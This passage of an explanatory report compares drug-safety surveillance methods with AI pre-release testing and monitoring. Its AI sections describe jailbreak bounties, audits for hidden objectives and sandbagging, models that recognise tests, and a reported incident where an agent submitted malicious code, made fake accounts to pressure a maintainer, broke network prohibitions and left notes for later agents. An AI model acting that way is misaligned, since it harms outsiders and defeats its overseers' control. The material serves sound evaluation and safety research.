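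A long delay can be reasonable, because the first death may be a coincidence and some drugs are worth a serious risk. These studies also cover only withdrawn drugs, so they can't show how often an early report was a false alarm. But the researchers found that when the first report came sooner after launch, the time from report to withdrawal was no shorter, so better detection alone may not get dangerous drugs off the market much sooner.

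### Changes to the systems in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). It replaces separate systems for drugs, vaccines and animal products, and the FDA planned to add medical devices, food and tobacco in May (CIDRAP, *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*). The FDA now publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter (Pharmaceutical Commerce, *FDA Vowes Improved Adverse Event Reporting With AEMS*). It had already begun publishing drug reports daily in August 2025. In Europe, new rules on how companies organise and document their drug monitoring took effect in February 2026.

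Faster publication may help outside researchers notice a pattern sooner. It could also help a rumour spread if people mistake a rise in reports caused by publicity for confirmation. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that AEMS doesn't change what companies have to report. AEMS also can't show how many people took a drug without coming to harm. For that, regulators need health records or insurance claims, which the FDA searches through its Sentinel system.

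## Searching health records for drug harms

Insurers and hospitals keep records of patients who took a drug and stayed healthy, as well as those it may have harmed. An insurer's payment records, called claims, list the medicines each person collected from a pharmacy and the diagnoses that followed. Researchers can use claims to count everyone who took the drug, compare them with people who didn't, and see how soon any harm came. For example, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes counting seizures 7–10 days after a combined vaccine for measles and other childhood diseases. Records also include harms that no doctor thought to blame on a drug, such as the heart attacks rofecoxib caused.

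But nobody collected these records for research. Madigan, Stang and colleagues (2014), in *A Systematic Statistical Approach to Evaluating Evidence from Observational Studies*, point out that a diagnosis in a claim may mean only that a doctor ordered a test to rule the disease out. Claims also leave out a lot, such as whether a patient smokes.

### Choosing a comparison

Researchers first decide which diagnoses count as the harm and how long after a patient takes the drug a diagnosis still counts. Then they need something to compare the result with.

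In a cohort study, researchers compare people who took the drug with people who didn't. Suppose 111 of 100,000 people who start a new painkiller have a liver injury within six months, compared with 74 of 100,000 who start an older one. The relative risk is 111/74 = 1.5. But doctors may have given the new drug to sicker patients. For instance, some drugs for stomach acid may seem to cause bleeding in the gut because doctors prescribe them for symptoms that can be early signs of bleeding. To adjust for such differences, researchers usually compare people with similar propensity scores. A propensity score is a person's chance of getting the drug given their age, sex and medical history. This method adjusts only for differences that appear in the records.

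A self-controlled case series includes only people who had the harm. Researchers compare how often it happened in the weeks after each person took the drug with how often it happened in the rest of that person's records, so differences between people, such as sex or genes, can't distort the result. Things that change over time still can.

A historical comparison checks the rate of harm after people take the drug against the rate in an earlier year. This is quick, but people's health and how doctors record it may have changed since then.

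The choice of method can change the answer. Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, tested whether the 2009 swine flu vaccine would appear to cause bruised toes, although it obviously doesn't cause them. Among about 156,000 vaccinations in one database, there were 14 bruised toes in the following four weeks. Based on the previous year's rate, the expected number was 3.4, so a simple historical comparison gave a relative risk of about 4. The self-controlled method gave 1.07. Vaccinated people probably differ from the general population in ways that lead to more diagnoses of every kind, such as being frailer or seeing doctors more often.

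### Trying the designs on harmless drugs

Bruised toes are a negative control. The list of real harms and negative controls used to test voluntary reports came from a project called OMOP, which also tried many study designs on that list in ten databases of health records. Madigan and colleagues describe the results from five of these databases, the largest covering 46.5 million people. OMOP's researchers ran seven methods with over 1,300 combinations of settings.

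Self-controlled methods were the best at telling real harms from negative controls in every database and for all four types of harm. With the best settings, they scored between 0.76 and 1.00 on the scale used for voluntary reports, where guessing scores 0.5. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results. With other settings, the same methods often did little better than guessing.

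The confidence intervals were much worse. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. For negative controls, where the true relative risk is 1, the intervals from self-controlled case series contained it 76% of the time on average, and those from cohort studies contained it below 50% of the time.

To find out how this affects published research, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, repeated three published analyses. One was a cohort study of liver injury from the tuberculosis drug isoniazid. The other two looked at bleeding in the gut from the antidepressant sertraline. One of these was a self-controlled case series, and the other was a case-control study, which checks whether people with the harm took the drug more often than similar people without it. All three gave results close to the originals and highly significant, with p-values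 below 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the drug has no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.)

The team then ran the same three analyses on negative controls, which are drugs with no known link to the harm. About 5% of these drugs should have produced a significant result by chance. In the isoniazid study, 17 of 34 did. In each of the sertraline studies, 33 of 46 did, even though one of them used the self-controlled design that did so well for OMOP. A design with a good record can still fail with particular settings or data, so researchers need to test the exact analysis they plan to use on negative controls.

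### Empirical calibration

Schuemie and colleagues (2014) also proposed a correction called empirical calibration. An ordinary p-value allows for chance but assumes the study has no bias. To calibrate it, researchers use the negative controls to estimate the bias and how much it varies, then test whether the drug's result is more extreme than bias and chance would be likely to produce.

They work with the logarithm of the relative risk. Call it $y$, and call its standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, $s$. If the bias in the negative controls has a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the calibrated test statistic is

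$$z = \frac{y - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

In the painkiller example, $y = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$, and with 111 and 74 cases $s$ is about 0.15. The ordinary calculation sets $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to zero:

$$z = \frac{0.405}{0.15} = 2.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.007$$

Now suppose that the bias in the negative controls centres on 0.1 with a spread of 0.2:

$$z = \frac{0.405 - 0.1}{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.15^2}} = \frac{0.305}{0.25} = 1.22 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.22$$

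The result is well within the range that this study design produces for harmless drugs, even though it looked very unlikely to be due to chance. Adding patients would shrink $s$ but not $\sigma$, so even an infinitely large study would need a relative risk of at least 1.64 to reach significance.

After calibration, between 6% and 11% of the negative controls in the three repeated studies were still significant, much closer to the intended 5%. The isoniazid result remained significant, with a p-value of 0.01. The p-values for sertraline rose to 0.71 and 0.84, so these two analyses leave open whether sertraline is safe.

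In a huge database, even a small bias can cause false alarms. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* describes a cohort study in which bias typically moved results by only about 6%, yet 10 of the 22 negative controls passed a strict significance test before calibration. After calibration, none of the controls passed, and neither did any of the eight skin diseases under study.

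### What calibration can hide

The obvious objection is that calibration also hides real harms. Suppose the painkiller study's bias comes from the same distribution as the negative controls' bias:

| | Ordinary p-value | Calibrated p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm if the drug is harmless | 28% | 5% |
| Chance of detecting a true relative risk of 1.5 | 80% | 37% |

*Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) found a similar loss in simulations and real health records, and called routine use of the method premature. In *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues blamed the biased study rather than the correction. In a crude comparison of two painkillers, celecoxib and diclofenac, the bias was so variable that no relative risk between 0.6 and 2.1 could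 have been significant after calibration. When they matched patients by propensity score, most of the bias disappeared and calibration made little difference. They added that anyone more worried about missing a harm than about false alarms can calibrate and then accept a higher, but known, rate of false alarms.

This is a good answer, but it depends on people raising the threshold. A regulator who keeps to 5% out of habit will miss more harms than before. Schuemie and some of the method's other developers work for Janssen, a drug company that would benefit from fewer alarms. However, their software is public, and the FDA funded some of their later work.

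Calibration also assumes that the drug's bias resembles the negative controls' bias. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen argued that a new drug may differ from the older drugs used as controls because doctors' prescribing habits change. In one of their simulations, the controls were badly biased but the drug of interest was hardly biased at all. Schuemie and colleagues had never seen controls like that in real data. When they calibrated each negative control using all the others, the false-alarm rate was about right, but they admit they have no evidence that this holds for drugs outside the set of controls. For a new drug, researchers can avoid part of the problem by keeping the drug the same and using harmless outcomes, such as ingrowing toenails, as controls.

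Finally, some negative controls may be real harms. In 2016, other researchers checked 233 of OMOP's controls against the medical literature. They found that 21 failed OMOP's own criteria and another 19 had some evidence of a link, so 40 (17%) were wrong or doubtful. Real harms among the controls make the bias look larger than it is, which makes calibration too cautious. But if 17% of the 46 controls in the sertraline studies were real harms, they would explain only about eight of the 33 significant results.

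Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, describes a version of calibration that allows for some invalid controls. In simulations, it detected real effects more often than the standard version. It should be especially useful for new drugs, since researchers know less about which outcomes are valid controls for them.

### Finding a harm early

To catch a harm quickly, researchers repeat the analysis as new records arrive, often every month. Each analysis is another chance for a false alarm. If nine analyses were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.95^9 \approx 37\%$. The true figure is lower because each month's analysis includes the earlier months' data, but it's still well above 5%.

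The FDA often corrects for this with a method called MaxSPRT. At each look, researchers calculate how much better the data fit the rate they observed than the rate they would expect if the product did nothing. In a historical comparison with $O$ observed and $E$ expected cases, this is

$$O \ln\frac{O}{E} - (O - E)$$

They raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that chance alone has a 5% probability of crossing it at least once across all the planned looks. For the bruised toes, 14 cases were observed and 3.43 were expected, which gives a result of about 9.1, far above the threshold of 1.73. MaxSPRT doesn't prevent this false alarm because it corrects only for chance.

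Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, therefore combined it with calibration. They looked at swine flu vaccinations once a month for nine months and counted how many negative controls raised an alarm:

| Correction | Historical comparison | Self-controlled case series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
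| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

In the historical comparison, bias caused more false alarms than repeated looks at the data did. This comparison was more careful than the one that gave bruised toes a relative risk of 4, because it adjusted for age and sex and used rates from people who had recently visited a doctor.

A low false-alarm rate isn't much use if the method takes years to detect a real harm. *Current Approaches to Vaccine Safety Using Observational Data*, a 2022 review, concluded that it was unclear which designs were most accurate. It also set out the plan for a large comparison by Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), the research network that succeeded OMOP. For that comparison, Schuemie and colleagues (2022) tested 25 variants of the main designs on six vaccines or groups of vaccines in four American databases, using 93 negative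 controls. Because few vaccine harms are well established, they made artificial ones by multiplying the negative controls' results by a fixed amount.

Most of the designs raised too many false alarms before calibration, especially case-control studies and historical comparisons. After calibration, self-controlled case series were the fastest at detecting small increases in risk. Historical comparisons did well when the vaccine quadrupled the risk, since a large effect can be detected despite the bias. The researchers had planned to measure how long each method took to detect 80% of the artificial harms, but they used 50% instead because almost no method reached 80% in the time available.

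In a *Corrigendum* later in 2022, the researchers reported that they had accidentally applied the multiplication twice, turning a doubling of risk into a fourfold increase. The methods therefore missed more harms, and took longer to find others, than the original figures showed, though the researchers say their conclusions still hold. The artificial harms may also have been easier to find than real ones, because researchers may look for a real harm in the wrong weeks after vaccination.

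### The FDA's Sentinel system

In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to set up a system that would use data on 100 million people to monitor drugs, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023). In this system, called Sentinel, insurers and health-care organisations keep their own patient records and convert them to a common format. Sentinel's operations centre sends them a program, and they run it and return summaries. By 2024 Sentinel had 13 of these partners, which were still adding to the records of about 128.7 million people (Sentinel Initiative, 2024).

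The FDA first used Sentinel for signal refinement, which means checking suspicions raised elsewhere, such as in voluntary reports. Duke-Margolis' *Implementation of Signal Detection Capabilities in the Sentinel System* (2018) discusses how to add signal detection, in which researchers look for harms that nobody has suspected. One method, tree-based scanning, arranges diagnoses in a tree, with specific ones such as a particular kind of hepatitis on the twigs and broad ones such as liver disease on the branches. A computer looks for excess cases at every level and adjusts for how many places it has looked. If a drug causes two extra cases of each of ten liver conditions, no single condition may stand out, but the branch will have 20 extra cases. Researchers have to be careful about checking a finding in the same database, because a bias that created the pattern could also appear to confirm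 it.

Sentinel's standard studies often take months, while custom-built ones can take several years. From 2016 to 2023, the FDA used Sentinel to evaluate 170 safety concerns. The results contributed to regulatory decisions on 75 of them, including drug label changes for 12. A study that finds no problem can also be valuable if it stops a false alarm from scaring patients away from a useful drug.

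According to the Sentinel System (2024), the FDA judged Sentinel insufficient to investigate 197 of 330 safety concerns between 2016 and 2021, or about 60%. Through 2024, the share was still about 58%. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* lists common reasons, such as insurance claims that lack the clinical detail to identify a harm accurately or leave out important differences between patients. Sentinel is adding hospitals' and doctors' own electronic records to fill some of these gaps. The law may also contribute to the high share, because the FDA can't order a company to study a safety problem until the agency finds both Sentinel and voluntary reports insufficient.

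Even when the FDA investigates a potential harm suggested by voluntary reports, it often has little other evidence. Physician's Weekly describes a study of 82 potential harms that the FDA identified from such reports in 2014–2015. The FDA had resolved 76 of them by the end of 2021. The researchers found relevant published studies for 57 of those 76, but relevant Sentinel assessments for only four. At least one published study supported the FDA's action in only 17 of the 57 cases.

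## Testing AI models before release with borrowed methods

Health records reveal a drug's harms only after many people have taken it. AI developers try to find a model's worst failures before the public uses it, and they have borrowed most of their methods from software security. They hire red teams, pay bounties, have AI agents search large numbers of scenarios, and alter the information an AI agent works with to see how the agent responds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses several of these methods. One of its tests went wrong in July 2026, and the investigation showed a lot about how far such tests can be trusted.

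### Red teams and bounties

AI red teams mostly attack a model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from, for example, helping someone make a biological weapon. A jailbreak is a way past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly any harmful request. UK AISI's experts have found jailbreaks in every system they have tested, so they also record how long it takes, which lets them compare two systems that both fail. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), they needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. But AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a 2026 technique that generates universal jailbreaks automatically, so the time an expert needs may soon be a poor measure of how hard a model is to attack.

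Anthropic offered a bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. But the model also refused many harmless requests, and a filter that blocked everything would have resisted the attacks just as well. Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests and let the public attack it in February 2025. Within about a week, four people had got past all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Bounties, like other searches, therefore need negative controls, such as harmless requests that the model should answer.

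A bounty also needs a rule for what counts as a failure. The team at curl can run a reported attack to see whether it works, but a chatbot's answer may be partly useful to a criminal, or dangerous only in combination with other answers. A fixed list of questions avoids arguments about payment, though it also directs where people look. In November 2024, AISI announced a different kind of bounty, which paid for new tests of dangerous abilities.

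### Letting one AI system test another

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of this work. Someone writes a short description of a situation, called a seed. An AI model called the auditor then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. It can adapt to what the tested model does. Another model reads the transcript and scores it.

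Simulated scenarios like these help test what a model will do when it has a chance to misbehave, which UK AISI considers much harder to test than what a model can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four models work as coding assistants in an AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The study found no confirmed sabotage, but two models often refused to do the work, which shows little about whether they would sabotage work they agreed to do. In later tests, UK AISI found that newer models refused much less often, and that one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, continued sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6.

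It is hard to tell how much of a model's possible behaviour such a search has covered. Code coverage does not help, because nearly every input runs the same code with different numbers. Researchers have tried counting how many of a network's artificial neurons the tests activate, but Harel-Canada and colleagues, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), found that image tests designed to activate more neurons exposed fewer faults.

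Evaluators count things they can list, such as types of harm, languages, tools or scenarios. They could also borrow a method that programmers use to decide when to stop fuzzing. Programmers estimate the chance that the next test will produce a new result by dividing the number of results seen only once by the number of tests. To do the same, evaluators have to decide when two conversations count as the same result. Suppose an evaluator sorts 1,000 transcripts into broad types of behaviour, and two types appear only once. The estimated chance that the next transcript shows a new type is about 0.2%. If the evaluator uses finer types and 300 of them appear only once, the estimate is 30%, although the transcripts are the same.

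There is no accepted measure because nobody has shown that any of these counts reliably predicts how many failures remain. A model can also behave differently on two prompts that mean the same to a person, so testing one doesn't cover the other.

### Planting a hidden objective

Evaluators can plant a fault in a model to learn more about what they miss. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores their answers. The researchers wrote fictional documents about 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained a version of Claude to exploit these mistakes and avoid admitting it.

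Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective. The three that found the objective could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it.

That is a good result, but all four teams were looking for the same planted fault, so it doesn't establish a detection rate of 75%. The difference in access may explain why the fourth team failed, but it could also have been unlucky or less skilled. The experiment also couldn't measure false alarms, because it had no harmless model for comparison.

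In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added harmless models to the search for sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and they had to score at least ten percentage points higher with it to prove that they had the ability. The other three performed normally but could have odd habits, such as using double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbagging models, but classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging.

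The second team then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This time it caught the sandbagging model it had missed before, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have gotten by labeling all five as sandbagging.

The experiment did show that training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question was enough to restore its full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was a poor way to identify those that were. But an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do can give every model this training before measuring it, without identifying which ones are sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password may be easier to overcome this way than sandbagging that a model developed by itself.

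Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with planted behaviours and an AI agent that investigates them. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviours. Those learned from made-up documents were easier to detect than those learned from demonstrations. A detection rate measured on planted faults could therefore be much too high or too low for faults that arise by accident.

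### Forecasting failures from near misses

Suppose a model refuses 1,000 harmful requests. The rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate but doesn't account for how close the model came to answering. Jones and colleagues measured this with each query's elicitation probability, $p$, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest values of $p$, and a larger set of queries will probably include some with even higher values.

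To forecast how bad the worst will be, they convert each probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Let $S$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of $S$ tends to follow a straight line:

$$\ln S = a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. In a set of $n$ queries, the worst should be about as bad as the top $1/n$ of all queries, so they set $S = 1/n$ and solve:

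$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a} \qquad\qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The slope $a$ is negative, so the forecast rises with $n$. In effect, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of $p$ by the same fraction. Suppose the line passes through a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> for the worst of 100 queries and 10<sup>−4</sup> for the worst of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink by a third again at each step:

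| Number of queries | Forecast chance of failure on the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, but 72% were within a factor of ten, so the average reflects some very large errors. They underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by an average factor of about 250.

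They also asked a model multiple-choice questions to see whether it would make unwanted choices, such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Across 100,000 sets of standing instructions, the forecasts were off by an average of about 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases where the small test hadn't produced the unwanted choice, which are the cases where a developer needs a forecast.

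A factor of 50 is a large error, but even a rough forecast can warn a developer that a model with no failures in testing will probably fail after release. The method's main weakness is that it assumes future queries will resemble the test queries, but attackers change their queries when an attack fails. Jones and colleagues also mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer requires sampling many answers to each query.

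### AISI's test goes wrong

In July 2026, UK AISI was running a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 unauthorised actions.

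Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm, but the behaviour had begun three days before anyone noticed. AISI had designed the exercise to measure skill, so it found this much more important failure partly by luck.

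Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of Mythos 5's 43, or 21%. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the figure is less reliable than it appears.

AISI had also carried out a kind of fault injection by accident, when mistaken instructions in some runs prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to use that network anyway in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. An impossible task evidently makes misbehaviour more likely, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

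Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then deliberately changed the information the agent had. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They ran the agent from the edited summary 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, using a program to imitate the internet.

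Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. With about four or more additions, it usually answered correctly when the researchers asked it separately whether the attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Carrying on as before was a failure in this test, although it would count as a success in a chaos experiment.

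Mythos 5 often argued, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was fictional. Its most common argument was that the maintainer's project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, which is common in real projects. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues found that all the clearly invalid arguments supported continuing the task, and they suspect that training rewards models for reaching convenient conclusions.

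### Did newer models behave better or recognise the test?

To find out whether this was an isolated case, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises with Petri. The table shows how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
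| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The two zeros mean different things. When GPT-5.5 didn't attack, it usually reasoned mainly about a practical obstacle, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because it ran out of room to continue in 153 of its 200 runs.

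Claude models newer than Mythos 5 attacked far less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. But these models also showed more awareness of being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from that awareness.

They measured test awareness by searching each model's written reasoning for suggestions that its behaviour was being tested, and by asking the model afterwards what the exercise was for. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility in only 2% of runs, but when asked, the model identified the exercise as a test of its behaviour 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers. Still, the lack of any mention in a model's reasoning is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised a test.

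A model may also think that its surroundings are simulated without realising that anyone is testing its behaviour. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools' results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. A model may behave better than usual if it realises that someone is judging its conduct, but worse if it thinks nobody real can get hurt. Astra's 32% could therefore exaggerate what it would do on the real internet.

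Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence when a model says that nothing around it is real. A model can be wrong about this. During the incident, Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated and attacked them anyway. OpenAI has reported that its models show signs of believing they are in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use, where the work is real.

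The results support a fairly firm conclusion about Mythos 5, because its behaviour in the simulations matched what it had done outside them. They support a much weaker one about Opus 5.5, which may have learned to respect limits or to recognise this sort of exercise, and probably some of both. A model can behave differently from one conversation to the next, whereas a bank has to hold the same loans on the day of a stress test as on the day after.

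AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic, and it left Astra out of its main analysis of the replays because the model recognised them so often. A more direct approach is to change a model's awareness that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Doing the same with Opus 5.5 in AISI's 100 exercises would help to separate the two explanations, although suppressing that activity could have other effects. Evaluators without access to a model's internals could make some exercises more obviously artificial than others and see whether the attack rate changes.

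### Repeatable runs, clear failures and lasting repairs

Evaluators can repeat their tests more easily than people in most of the fields they borrow from. They can save an agent's work just before a bad decision, change one sentence and rerun the agent from that point hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a bank or a nuclear plant. But to do this safely they have to simulate the outside world, and a model that detects the simulation may act differently than it did the first time.

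Clear signs of failure are less common. Sandbagging and hidden objectives are harder to recognise than submitting malicious code to a stranger. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter, since *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in another AISI study cheated on hacking tasks and that most wouldn't admit it. Evaluators therefore rely on models to read the transcripts. In AISI's 100 exercises, Opus 5 acted as the auditor and also classified the results, including its own. If it tends to overlook some kind of misconduct, the counts will be too low for every model that behaves that way. People can check a sample of its verdicts, but they are most likely to miss the most subtle failures.

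Lasting repairs are the hardest to achieve. A programmer who fixes a bug can add a test that fails if the bug returns. A developer can train a model not to repeat a failure, but the model may learn to avoid it only in situations like the one in training. Good behaviour also does not carry over reliably to the next model. In AISI's exercises, each newer GPT model attacked more often than the one before it. Developers therefore need to test each new model, with new scenarios if they have trained on the old ones.

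AISI's most dependable fix was to change the test itself. It no longer gives agents internet access by default in its hacking exercises. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved as intended, along with monitoring that can stop an agent during a run. These measures limit the damage even if the next model behaves worse than Mythos 5.

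## Estimating rare AI risks and watching models in use

Tests like AISI's measure how often a model misbehaves in a particular exercise. Developers also have to judge risks that have never come up, such as an agent secretly copying the company's code to an outside server. Researchers have tried to adapt hazard analysis and probabilistic safety assessment to estimate these risks. Once people are using a model, someone also has to notice the harms that testing missed. Developers and governments are building something like drug-safety reporting to do this, though several parts are still missing.

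### STPA on an AI research agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analysed an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. The agent can edit the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Mylius used a design from other researchers, who had already sketched an argument that certain safeguards would keep such an agent under control.

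The analysis lists six losses and 18 hazards, then follows one hazard (the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders) and one loss (the company loses its intellectual property). It then diagrams who controls what. In the diagram, a weaker but more trustworthy model and a second copy of the agent rate how suspicious the agent's work looks, a human auditor checks suspicious cases, and a team of developers can shut the agent down.

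Mylius then uses STPA's standard questions to ask how each command could go wrong. The team might fail to shut the agent down during a theft, shut it down when nothing has happened, act too late, or leave it off for too long. The last step is to ask why each failure might happen. For example, the team might delay because managers want an urgent project finished, everyone agrees that closer monitoring will do for now, and the security staff have no authority to insist. An obvious remedy is to let security staff shut the agent down without asking the research managers.

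In another scenario, the company wipes the agent's memory between tasks, but the agent hides notes in ordinary files and reads them later. Something similar happened a year later in AISI's incident, when one agent left messages that later agents found and used.

The result is a list of scenarios without probabilities. The scenarios come from the analyst's imagination and a diagram of a published sketch, not of a real company. Nobody had a second group brainstorm without STPA for comparison, so it's unclear how much the method added. A blind test like the one at the nuclear plant would be more informative. Analysts could list scenarios based on an AI company's safeguards as they stood in early 2026, then check whether the list includes the incidents that followed.

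A common objection is that the analysis takes too much work. Mylius answers with a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that, if fixed, could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. AI models can change a lot in five months, but the safeguards and the people in the diagram change more slowly, so much of the analysis should be reusable.

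### Putting numbers on the scenarios

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) want assessors to estimate risks as well as describe scenarios. Assessors go through a system's abilities, knowledge and tools, ask what harm each could make possible, and trace the steps from there to damage in the wider world. They assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

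The estimates rest partly on test results and red-team findings and partly on the assessors' judgement. The probability ranges are wide, often spanning a factor of ten, and combining steps widens them further. Suppose a harm requires three steps, each with a chance of between 1% and 10%. Multiplying the lowest values gives 1 in a million, and the highest give 1 in 1,000. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, they will partly cancel, and the likely range shrinks from a factor of 1,000 to about 50. But an assessor who is too optimistic about one step may well be too optimistic about all three, in which case the errors would not cancel.

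The main objection to these numbers is that too little evidence supports them. Nuclear analysts have never seen most of the accidents they study, but they know how often pumps and generators break. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that AI has no comparable history, that a neural network can't be divided into components with separate failure rates, and that a model's behaviour can change with each round of training. They compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic. They therefore use bands instead of exact figures and state every assumption so that others can challenge it. Mylius thinks expert judgement without numbers may suit unprecedented events.

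Developers can measure some of the steps that could lead to an AI accident. They can run an agent thousands of times in a simulation and count how often it tries to steal data, then stage thefts and count how often the monitor catches them. Nuclear engineers can't flood a plant a thousand times to get similar rates. The AI rates apply only to one model under test conditions, and the next release may make them obsolete. But developers can still use them to judge, for instance, whether a better monitor would reduce the risk more than tighter limits on internet access. I would trust an estimate of the total risk, such as "1 in 100,000 per year", much less.

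### METR's review of Anthropic's claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) as low. The rating in February was "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report's argument is a mostly qualitative chain of claims: the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

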